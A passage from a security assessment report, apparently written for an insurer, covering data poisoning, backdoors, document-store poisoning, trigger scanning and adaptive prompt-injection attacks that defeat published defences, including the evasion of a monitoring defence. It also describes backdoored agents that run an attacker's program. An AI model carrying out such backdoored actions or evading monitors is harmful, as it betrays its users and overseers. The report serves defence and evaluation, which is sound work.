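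An accuracy test misses the backdoor if none of its letters contain the phrase. A test set drawn at random from the same 50,000 letters would miss it too. About five of 1,000 such letters would contain the phrase, but the expected answer for each would be the attacker's reply, so the test would count the backdoor as correct behaviour. An accuracy test can also miss the effect of the dishonest garage's stickers on the damage grader. If the garage's photos end up in the test set, the model grades them correctly, because those cars really are badly damaged.

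According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the trigger can be several pieces of text spread over a conversation, or even the act of fine-tuning the model, rather than a phrase. A downloaded model could therefore pass every test on arrival but misbehave after the insurer fine-tunes it, so the insurer has to test it again then.

### Getting poisoned pages into training data

For years, researchers studying data poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could do this.

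Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a domain expires, an attacker can buy it and serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* calculated that $60 would have bought control over 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million images.

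The other method exploits Wikipedia's regular snapshots, which many developers use for training. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot process copies articles in a predictable order. An attacker who adds false text to an article just before it is copied gets that text into the snapshot, where it stays after volunteers have corrected the live page.

Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a hash of each item so that users can detect whether a downloaded picture has been swapped. Six of the ten datasets they studied adopted such checks. However, a hash also changes when a website harmlessly resizes or compresses a picture. The insurer would face this problem if its training records linked to photos on garages' websites. It should keep its own copies of the photos and store their hashes separately.

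### The near-constant number of documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and larger models generally got proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens.

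The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each document began with an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. To poison 0.1% of that text, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

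Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They planted a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The insurer's 50,000 letters fall within that range, so collecting more clean letters would probably not weaken an attack.

ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a language model "of any size", but the experiments behind that figure stopped at 13 billion parameters. They also planted a simple behaviour during pre-training and did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says in its summary that attackers are limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their pages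 into the training data, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

### Backdoors that make an agent act

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor meant to trigger a more dangerous behaviour, making an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They also included the later training, using only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

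One trigger was a folder path containing the company name "anthropic". The attacker would not have to plant such a path, because it could occur naturally on that company's computers. The largest model ran the attacker's command for 92.7% of requests with such a path, and the smallest did so for 13.1%. A request counted as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

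The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones in ordinary tests. At 4 billion parameters, poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and clean models averaged 58.3%.

This attack needed far more than 250 poisoned documents. A share of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents in this experiment. In tests with a rare string of characters as the trigger, the success rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4% as the number of poisoned documents fell from 500,000 to 2,500. The 1.4% is only a rough indication, because each figure comes from a single training run and the smaller of the two lowest amounts had the higher success rate. Still, making a model take harmful actions seems to require more poisoned documents than making it produce gibberish, so 250 should not be treated as a general threshold.

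The wording of the poisoned documents also affected the success rate. Documents that imitated a conversation between a user and an agent succeeded only 3.2% of the time for the folder-path trigger on the largest model. The 92.7% success rate came from documents that stated the rule as a fact in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change. A reviewer would find these harder to recognise as poison.

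Later training on clean data does not reliably disable a backdoor. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor survived such training almost undiminished. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), however, reports that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted in fine-tuning. The insurer can't tell in advance whether clean training would disable a backdoor in its own model.

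### Poisoning the document store

An attacker can poison a document store without tampering with the model's training. They add a document containing a false statement and wait for the model to repeat it. Unlike indirect prompt injection, this attack doesn't require an instruction in the document, so a guardrail that looks for instructions may let the document through.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) explain that an attack succeeds only if the search retrieves the planted text for the attacker's chosen question and the text leads the model to the attacker's chosen answer. They therefore wrote each text in two parts, one resembling the question and one supporting the false answer. Adding five such texts per question to a store of 2.68 million produced the false answer 97% of the time on one dataset.

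Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, objects that this test was too easy for the attacker. The system retrieved five texts per question, so the attacker's five could fill the context, leaving no correct document to contradict them. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) had already restricted the attacker to one text per question. The attack texts present the correct answer as outdated, which undermines the correct documents retrieved alongside them.

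Korn tried this attack on four system designs that used the same language model. Two of them answered about 92% of the questions correctly without the attack. Of the questions each had answered correctly, the attack succeeded on 81.9% for a plain system that passes ten retrieved passages to the model, and on 24.4% for a system that lets the model use small programs to search and compare a larger body of text. A third design, in which ten copies of the model debate the passages, failed to answer 41.4% of questions even without an attack, though Korn's version differed from the original design.

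All of Korn's questions had a correct passage among the first ten search results. The insurer may do worse, because the claimant's own letter is the only source for many facts about a claim. Policy terms are easier to protect. If the assistant takes them only from a folder that the policy department controls, a claimant's letter about "updated" terms can't change its answer.

### Provenance and write permissions

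The assessor traces provenance by establishing where each item came from, when it arrived and who changed it. For the 50,000 letters, the assessor could draw 100 at random and compare each with the original in the claims system. A training file with no original, or with different text, is a serious finding. If all 100 match, the 95% upper bound on the share of inserted or altered files is still about 3%, or 1,500 letters. A program that compares hashes avoids this uncertainty because it can check all 50,000.

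Provenance records show whether someone tampered with the data after they arrived, but not whether a genuine letter from a dishonest garage contains poison. They do let the insurer find everything that garage sent and remove it at once. They also let the insurer cap how much training data any one source contributes. The cap should come from a trial on the insurer's own model, because published results differ. The attack in the gibberish experiment failed with 100 documents, but *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports a success rate above 90% after poisoning only 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%).

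The assessor then lists the accounts and programs that can change training files, ratings or the document store, and tries to use each one to change a copy. OWASP recommends keeping training data in separate areas with restricted access and logging suspicious changes, such as those made outside office hours. This review shows who could tamper with the data today, but finding out whether somebody did so last year depends on how far back the logs go.

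The assessor can check that a downloaded model file matches the developer's release, but usually can't trace the model any further back, so the insurer has to rely on the developer's account of the pre-training data.

### Reading a random sample

Suppose reviewers read 500 of the 50,000 letters and 250 letters are poisoned. Each letter they draw has a 0.5% chance of being poisoned, so the chance of including at least one is:

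> 1 − (1 − 250/50,000)^500 ≈ 92%

With 50 poisoned letters, the chance is only about 39%. Both figures assume that the reviewer recognises a poisoned letter on reading it. A letter from a real garage with a slightly odd phrase and a friendly reply may look like any other, so the real chances are lower:

| Poisoned letters | Reviewer recognises all of them | Recognises half | Recognises one in ten |
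|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 92% | 71% | 22% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% | 5% |

A clean audit of 500 letters is weak evidence that the data has not been poisoned, even if the reviewers miss nothing. The 95% upper bound on the poisoned share is 0.6%, or 300 letters, which is more than the attacker in this example used. The reviewers would have to read about 3,000 letters to have a 95% chance of including at least one of 50 poisoned ones. At three minutes each, that takes 150 hours, compared with 25 hours for 500.

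The insurer can get more from the same 25 hours by reading letters from those who would profit from a backdoor, such as the garages that send the most invoices. The percentages above don't apply to this sample, because it isn't random. A sensible plan is to split the time between a random sample and a targeted one and report the results separately.

### Outliers and duplicates

A program can compare all 50,000 letters and list near-identical texts, bursts of letters from one source, and replies that differ from what a second model would have written. The most useful way to look for backdoors is to search for phrases that occur in at least 20 letters and nearly always lead to the same decision. This search would flag our 250 letters along with many harmless form letters, and a person would have to sort them.

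The program can look for objects or patterns that appear mainly in photos with one grade. This might reveal the garage's sticker, but it would also pick out tow trucks, which often appear in the background of genuine photos of badly damaged cars.

Attackers can avoid these searches by varying their texts. Hu and colleagues had a language model write poisoned documents on 10,000 topics in 50 styles, which leaves few duplicates to find. *RAGSentinel* (2026) observes that fluent generated documents lack the odd tokens that older attacks left behind, so a filter that examines only the text relies on material the attacker controls. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) reports that a gibberish detector flagged 70% of prompts whose trigger used lookalike characters, but only 4–6% of those whose trigger was an ordinary word. A search that finds nothing therefore rules out little beyond careless poisoning.

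### Scanning a model for triggers

If the insurer has the model's parameters, the assessor can also search the model itself for backdoors. Microsoft published a scanner for this in February 2026. It feeds the model markers from the model's own chat format, which can make it repeat fragments of its training data. Backdoored models tend to repeat the poisoned examples especially. The scanner collects strings from this output as possible triggers and ranks them by how strongly each one dominates the model's attention and makes its answer predictable. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, since part of it often activates the backdoor.

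*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a false-alarm rate as high as 20% would still be consistent with that result. Microsoft says that the scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied outputs, and describes it as one component of a defence.

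Other researchers tested the scanner on 18 models poisoned to give biased output on a whole type of task (*Localize-and-Detect*, 2026). It flagged none of them, because they had no trigger to find, though it did detect two models with explicit triggers. For instance, if poisoned letters taught the assistant to be generous with all windscreen claims, a trigger scan would probably miss it, but comparing the assistant's decisions with those of experienced staff might reveal the problem.

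The assessor can improve the odds of finding a trigger by testing guesses. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that ranking a list of candidate strings by attack success identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked, while three automatic gradient-based searches never did. The ranking method requires a list that contains the trigger and some idea of what the attacker wants. For the insurer, the list could include garages' names, reference codes and the phrases from the duplicate search. The assessor inserts each one into 50 ordinary letters and counts how many decisions change in the claimant's favour.

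Only the last of these scans works through a vendor's interface alone. The insurer rents its current model, so it can try candidate strings but can't inspect the model's internals.

### A poisoning trial on a copy

In a poisoning trial, the tester poisons a copy of the system to measure how much poisoned data the attack requires and what the attacker would gain. The trial does not show whether somebody has already poisoned the real system.

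The insurer's test budget pays for two retraining runs of the damage grader. Suppose the busiest garage sends 300 photos of badly damaged cars a year. In one run, the tester adds a sticker to those 300 photos and leaves the grades unchanged. In the other, the photos stay as they are. The tester then gives both models 200 photos of lightly damaged cars, each with and without the sticker. The results might be:

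| Model | Grade too high, no sticker | Grade too high, sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary photos | 6 of 200 | 8 of 200 |
| Trained on stickered photos | 6 of 200 | 90 of 200 |

The sticker causes few errors in the ordinary model, so the poisoned photos caused nearly all of the 90 errors. The tester should also try a different sticker. If it works too, the garage would not need to use the same one each time.

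A failed trial would prove less than a successful one. In the gibberish experiment, 100 documents had no effect but 250 worked, so a failure with 300 photos wouldn't rule out success with 600. Training results also vary by chance, and one run per condition isn't enough to measure that variation. With only two runs, the tester should use the largest number of photos that a single source could realistically supply.

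A trial on the document store needs no training, so the tester can do many more runs. Korn's experiment is a good model. The tester picks 20 questions that staff often ask and runs each 30 times with a clean store, 30 times with a plainly wrong document added, and 30 times with a hostile document that calls the correct answer outdated. The plainly wrong document represents the honest mistakes and old versions that every company has in its files. If it misleads the assistant as often as the hostile one, the insurer needs better document management whether or not anyone attacks it.

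The tester must label all poisoned data and models, keep them off the production network and delete them after the trial. Otherwise, a poisoned copy of the grader could end up in production, and the test itself would have introduced a backdoor into the insurer's system.

### Testing rollback

Rollback means returning the system to a state from before the poisoning. To test it, the assessor names a garage and asks the insurer to remove everything that garage ever contributed. The assessor times how long staff take to find its photos and letters, delete them from the training data and the document store, retrain both models and check them against the acceptance criteria again. If the insurer has kept the poisoned grader from the trial, it can rehearse the rollback on that copy and check that the sticker no longer works.

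The exercise often fails for simple reasons. Nobody may have kept the current model's training data, or the only saved model may be last month's, which already contains the backdoor. The insurer ranked its threats by the cost of three months of undetected attacks, so it should keep dated copies of its data and models for longer than that. OWASP also recommends version control for feedback data, so that staff can remove one user's ratings.

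Rollback can't help the insurer choose which date to return to. It also can't remove a backdoor that came with the downloaded model, because every saved version contains it. The insurer would have to replace the model, so the drill should include switching to a substitute.

### How much effort a rare attack deserves

There are few confirmed cases of poisoning in commercial systems. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset in 2023, and the best-known cases, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, involved systems that learned directly from the public. Since 2023, according to ExecutiveGov, the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, has tried to make chatbots repeat propaganda. Follow-up research found that popular chatbots cite the network's sites, but this doesn't prove that anyone poisoned their training data, because the chatbots may have found the sites through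 web search. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports on activists who deliberately publish corrupted material, and considers commercial models much harder to poison than these activists hope.

The scarcity is weak evidence of safety, because a good backdoor leaves ordinary test results unchanged and the attacker has no reason to reveal it. Another possible explanation is that poisoning training data is slow and unreliable. The attacker has to wait for the next training run, can't be sure the poison will be included, and may find that later training has removed it. Someone who wants €500 from the insurer can instead send an email with a hidden instruction and see within days whether it worked.

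Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, since the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. This advantage exists only where the defender can inspect them. The insurer can inspect its own letters, photos and document store, but not the pre-training data of a model that somebody else built. TechRadar also points out that hospitals and banks often train on narrower data, with fewer checks, than large AI companies do, and an insurer's photo archive fits that description.

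The insurer should therefore start with the document store, which anyone can reach by email, and then check the claim photos, because garages have access and a financial motive. Hashes, source records and a limit on each garage's share cost little and also help with ordinary data errors. A trigger scan is worth running once on any downloaded model, but the insurer shouldn't pay for weeks of searching its parameters.

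The insurer can do little about poisoned pre-training data except choose its developer carefully and limit what the assistant may do. Hu and colleagues likewise consider checks on an agent's actions more practical than a guarantee of clean data. If the payment software blocks payments to any account not listed in the claim, it will also block those a backdoored model attempts, even if nobody finds the trigger.

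## How well do benchmark scores predict security in operation?

Benchmark scores poorly predict how often attacks on a running system will succeed. Benchmarks use known attacks on standard tasks to compare models, whereas real attackers choose their own methods, and many avoid the model altogether. Scores can still help the insurer choose a language model or notice that an update has weakened its assistant.

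### What RobustBench and AgentDojo measure

A robustness benchmark fixes the data, the changes an attacker may make, the attacks and the metric. RobustBench is a public leaderboard for image classifiers, and AgentDojo tests agents that use tools:

| | RobustBench (CIFAR-10 table) | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 10,000 tiny photos in ten classes, such as cats and lorries | Simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks |
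| Allowed changes | Up to 8 out of 255 per colour value | Text inserted into something a tool returns |
| Attacks | AutoAttack, plus stronger attacks where somebody has found one | Fixed texts |
| Metric | Robust accuracy, listed beside clean accuracy | Share of users' tasks completed, attack success rate |

In April 2026, the model in 33rd place in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table had a robust accuracy of 60.04%, and a model from 2019 was in 36th place with 59.53%. The difference is about 50 of the 10,000 photos, so a different set of photos could have reversed the order.

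RobustBench's maintainers worry that developers will tune their defences to AutoAttack. In their project description, copied on the software directory Ecosyste.ms, they therefore invite attacks designed for one particular model. The table already lists one model at 58.50% because its developers tested it with another attack in addition to AutoAttack.

AgentDojo pairs a user's task, such as finding out who is coming to an event, with an attacker's task, such as emailing a stranger. The attacker's text is in something the agent reads while working, and a program checks which tasks the agent carried out. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports that the benchmark has 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. Attacks also make agents worse at users' tasks. According to Talluri's summary, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 69% of these tasks normally but only 45% under attack.

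A public record of AgentDojo results from Stanford AIMS Lab covers 29 agents and 1,081 test items. About a quarter of the agent-item pairs have no result, so two agents' average scores may be based on different items.

### Attackers adapt to the defence

AgentDojo's fixed texts show whether a defence stops attacks its designers could have studied beforehand. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' attempts to make a model break its own rules).

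In all their attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes a text, scores the system's response and uses the most promising texts to write the next ones. In the search attack, one language model rewrites the texts and another scores each attempt from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries per scenario. In another version, the attacking model also learns from its scores through further training. The team used gradients against one defence and recruited people to attack others.

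The results for seven of the defences, on 80 AgentDojo test cases, allow a direct comparison between a fixed attack and the search:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
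| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The eighth defence, MetaSecAlign, is a model trained to resist injections. Its developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. The other four defences did no better. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a prompt meant to prevent jailbreaks, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which train the model on known attacks. Against Data Sentinel, which checks whether a document distracts a model from a secret test task, the attacker got the model to do a different job with over 80% accuracy.

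An attack is more likely to succeed if the attacker knows how the defence works. The defence MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON attributes the call to the retrieved text. On one model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON. When given a description of how MELON worked, the search produced instructions that applied only during the real request, and it succeeded 95% of the time.

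In their abstract, Nasr and colleagues report attack success rates above 90% against most defences, but the rates depend on the model being defended. On GPT-5 Mini, their attack search succeeded less than 90% of the time against every defence. They expect that a larger budget would close this gap, but did not test this. They also conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness, yet Spotlighting cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Each figure comes from a single search per case, so luck may explain some of that drop, but probably not all of it.

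#### The human contest

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes on 40 AgentDojo challenges, and together they beat all 40. On the 29 scenarios that the search program also attempted, it succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them may have tried a scenario, whereas the search program had one run. Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search program.

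The search program received the filters' confidence scores, and the contestants watched the agent's tool calls as they happened. A fraudster who emails the insurer sees neither. But anyone can rent a popular language model, download most of these filters, and practise on a rough copy of the insurer's system. The copy would lack the insurer's system prompt and tools, so some attacks that work on it would fail at the insurer.

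The paper leaves out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because they would block the attacks by design in most of the scenarios. These defences suit fewer tasks.

#### Adaptive tests for the insurer

The same problem affects tests of new model versions. CAISI, a centre at NIST, found that an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted earlier attacks much better than the previous version. When CAISI developed attacks for the upgraded model, the success rate rose sharply. A vendor that reruns old attacks on a new model can therefore report an improvement that does not hold against new attacks.

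For the claims assistant, the tester could have a search program write emails and use the payment ledger to score them. Emails should earn partial credit, for example when the assistant opens the payment tool without completing a payment, because the program can't improve them if every score is zero. At 800 emails and five model calls per email, one scenario takes 4,000 calls, or a little over an hour at one call a second.

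The tester must then send the best email again in fresh runs, because the best of 800 attempts may have worked by luck. A person should also check how the email worked. One of the attack programs used by Nasr and colleagues learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, so the higher score did not measure the strength of the defence.

### Criminals often use other methods

Many benchmarks for image models assume an attacker who computes gradients. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found no incident in the AI Incident Database that stemmed from such an attack, so they examined three cases from industry instead.

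One was a commercial phishing detector that marked about 9,000 web pages as uncertain in July 2022. Most of these pages simply looked unlike anything in the training data. The rest included the cropped and blurred pages described earlier, which used tricks known for decades.

In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A benchmark that counts only queries would rank the winner's attack higher, but a criminal who pays for working time might prefer the third-place team's attack.

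Research papers rarely measure such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted people's time. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that finding a manipulated input is cheap compared with building a tool that produces many different ones without leaving a recognisable mark.

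The evidence does not prove the claim in the paper's title, as the team admits. An incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed. The phishing sample has a similar gap because it consists of pages the detector was unsure about. A good gradient attack can make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence, and such a page would not have been in the sample. The cases are also several years old, and language models have probably made attack software easier to write since then.

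Later papers often repeat the claim without adding evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, cites the same researchers to support its statement that no gradient attacks have been documented. But it does give good reasons why such attacks would be hard in that field, where outsiders can't see the model's parameters or query it freely.

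Nasr and colleagues note in their separate Gmail study that an attacker can also work without gradients. For the insurer, who computes gradients therefore matters less than which altered photos a claimant can produce and upload.

Published tests can overstate the danger too. According to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, papers report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but such attacks work less well on real cloud services. The paper attributes the difference to common mistakes in the experiments. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS. One of its categories is attacks that academics carried out without malice, sometimes on production systems, and it is unclear who would want to carry out such attacks maliciously.

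Nasr and colleagues want defences tested against the strongest possible attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. The two positions fit different decisions. A company that sells a filter to thousands of clients should expect somebody to study it closely. The insurer can accept a filter that stops only copied attacks if the payment software limits how much can be stolen in other attacks.

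### The model is one part of the system

Facebook's spam detection, the third case in the study by Apruzzese and colleagues, has four layers. The first layers, which often use no machine learning, block attacks that need many attempts. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few messages reach. The system combines the results of several layers and doesn't respond at once, so spammers may never learn which message led to their detection. Testing only the model in the last layer would overestimate the spammers' chances of success.

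The insurer's figures can differ in the same way. In the test of the damage grader, 290 of the 800 photos that a fraudster could exploit (36%) got a higher grade. If only 90 of them still get a higher grade after the app shrinks and compresses them, the rate falls to 11%. If assessors then catch a third of those 90, 60 photos remain, or 7.5% of the 800.

Benchmark scores can also overstate security. The reported way into McKinsey's Lilli was a database flaw, which no benchmark for language models would have found. If a fraudster could change a damage grade in the insurer's database, the grader's robust accuracy would not prevent the fraud.

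Additional layers help only if they stop attacks that the existing layers miss. Nasr and colleagues bypassed the combinations of filters they tried, which is another reason to enforce payment limits in ordinary software.

### Averages hide the worst case

Suppose 61% of the grader's test photos keep their correct grade after computed pixel changes, 92% after cropping and 90% after blurring, an average of 81%. But a fraudster can try all three methods on a photo and use whichever works. At most 61% of the photos withstand all three, and the share could be as low as 43% if each method fools the grader on different photos.

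Talluri found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness when he tested leading RobustBench models against several kinds of change. This result comes from a preprint, so the exact size of the gap needs confirmation. He also summarises MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing.

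The human contest shows that average attack success rates can be misleading for agents. Against one model, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard, a filter that should make attacks harder, compared with 9.3% without it. This is probably because different people attempted the two challenges, or because some of them kept resubmitting a text that worked. In another challenge, the rate for GPT-5 was 0.0%. If somebody did beat that challenge, as the paper reports, the single success, which is all an attacker needs, came among more than 2,000 submissions.

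An average also depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. Nasr and colleagues left out AgentDojo's banking tasks because they considered them currently less realistic for agents. These are the tasks closest to the insurer's payment tool. The insurer should ask any vendor for results by type of task and look first at the worst result among the types relevant to its own use.

### Certified robustness

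A benchmark score reflects only the attacks that somebody tried. Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no change to an input within a radius r alters the model's output, so it also covers attacks within that radius that nobody has invented yet.

The most widely applicable method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a photo and takes the most common answer. If a large majority of noisy copies agree, a small change to the original can't overturn the vote. Suppose the grader uses photos of 224 by 224 pixels, with colour values between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.25. The grader says "light" for 920 of 1,000 noisy copies. Allowing for chance, the true share is at least about 90%, which leaves at most 10% for any other grade. The radius is then:

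> r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(0.90) − Φ⁻¹(0.10)) = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The radius measures the total change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. Because the method samples the noise, the proof holds with high probability rather than certainty.

Spread evenly over the photo, a radius of 0.32 allows each colour value to change by only about 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 255. RobustBench's limit of 8 per value corresponds to a radius of about 12 on a photo of this size. A sticker in the windscreen would also exceed the certified radius many times over.

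Other methods calculate the possible range of outputs layer by layer and give answers that are certain. They require special training and so much computing power that they suit only smaller models. The proofs also hold only if the verification software is correct. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a study that found bugs in three established verification programs.

#### Do certificates imply security?

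Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that robustness certificates do not yet show that a model is secure. A certificate gives the distance to the nearest input that would get a different answer, but the current answer may itself be wrong. If a fraudster has already altered a photo of a scratched door so that the model grades the damage "severe", the altered photo may have a certificate too, which would guarantee that small changes leave the wrong grade in place. In the paper's extreme example, a model that gives the same answer to everything can certify every input and still be useless.

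This is a sound objection to using certificates to detect tampering, because the insurer can't conclude from an uploaded photo's certificate that the photo is unaltered.

But Cullen and colleagues go too far when they say that a certificate implies no inherent security. Suppose the honest photo of the scratched door would get "light" with a radius of 0.32. Any altered version within that radius must also get "light", even though the insurer never sees the original. Before release, the insurer can measure certified accuracy, the share of its labelled test photos that get the right grade with at least a chosen radius. This is a lower limit on robust accuracy against every attack within that radius. The useless model would score low, because its constant answer would be wrong for most photos.

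Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker who stays within the limit, but nothing forces an insurance claimant to do so. Cropping or rotating a photo changes it far more than the radius allows, and the usual certificates do not cover such changes. The threat model is therefore the main reason the paper's practical conclusion holds for the damage grader.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can guide an attacker, because they show which changes can't succeed. The insurer should follow their simple remedy and keep certificates away from customers. The risk that managers will misread "certified" and cancel other safeguards is harder to remove.

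### What practitioners know and believe

Clients' staff often have little experience with attacks on AI systems. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises several studies from 2020 to 2023. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure such systems. Boenisch and colleagues studied 72 participants and found low awareness of security and privacy threats, because functionality took priority. Bieringer and colleagues found that practitioners at small companies often confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people and identified a lack of exposure to the attacks and tools as a main obstacle.

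Some practitioners saw no reason to secure their models. Asked whether they did, one respondent to a survey by Grosse and colleagues replied "Why do so?", and the survey became known for that answer. Grosse presented the survey at a research seminar in July 2022, where several people from industry remarked that real attackers guess. The seminar led Apruzzese and colleagues to write their paper.

The 2026 study by Kakkad and colleagues adds less new evidence than its date suggests, because they surveyed only 12 professionals and recruited some of them at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. The others came through a university's alumni network. People with education or work experience in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning alone made no clear difference. The team ran six tests of whether background was related to concern, and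 after the usual correction for multiple tests, only the result for a privacy background would remain significant.

In the academic part of the study, students at Carnegie Mellon University tried two hacking exercises, which included poisoning a model's training data. Kakkad and colleagues conclude that such exercises engage students' interest. Interest doesn't show that the students can secure a model, and the academic and industry groups did such different things that the study provides little evidence about how industry and academia differ.

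None of these studies measured how often attacks happen, so the practitioners' lack of concern is poor evidence of low risk. But it does affect how a consulting firm should report scores, because an engineer who has never run an attack may read "61% robust accuracy" as a prediction that 39% of fraudulent photos will succeed. The firm should therefore state whether a customer could make the changes that the tester allowed.

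### What benchmark scores are good for

The AgentDojo results also include evidence for benchmarks. Without extra defences, the fixed attack succeeded against four models 0%, 5%, 30% and 35% of the time, while the search succeeded against the same models 75%, 96%, 100% and 100% of the time. The fixed attack greatly understated the risk, but it ranked the models in the same order as the search, except for the two that tied at 100% under the search.

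A benchmark can't help a buyer choose between products when they all score close to zero. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time against both PIGuard and MELON, but the search-based attack then succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and 89% against MELON.

Fixed attacks also resemble what some attackers do. A person who copies a prompt injection from a website does not plan to adapt it, so a filter that blocks known texts will stop many such attempts. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful for this purpose. Tests of a filter should also include ordinary tasks, because the filter can interfere with them. Gemini completed 74% of users' tasks without a filter but only 39% with PIGuard. With PromptGuard it still completed 72%, but that filter hardly slowed the search for a working attack.

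Because a benchmark stays the same, it can catch regressions, where an update breaks something that used to work. If the assistant resisted 98 of the insurer's 100 nightly attacks in May but only 80 in June, something has changed, even if nobody knows how well it would withstand a new attack.

Standard tests have also revealed errors in researchers' own claims. AutoAttack did this for dozens of image models, and a shared leaderboard makes such errors easier to spot.

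### Which decisions a score can support

| Decision for the insurer | Can a benchmark score support it? |
|---|---|
| Choosing three language models to test further | Yes, if the vendors used the same benchmark version and number of attempts |
| Rejecting a filter that misses published attacks | Yes |
| Stopping an update that has weakened the assistant | Yes, with the same fixed tests before and after |
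| Choosing between two products whose scores differ slightly | No, the insurer should test both on a copy of its own system |
| Releasing the assistant | No, because the benchmark doesn't include the insurer's tools, prompts or letters |
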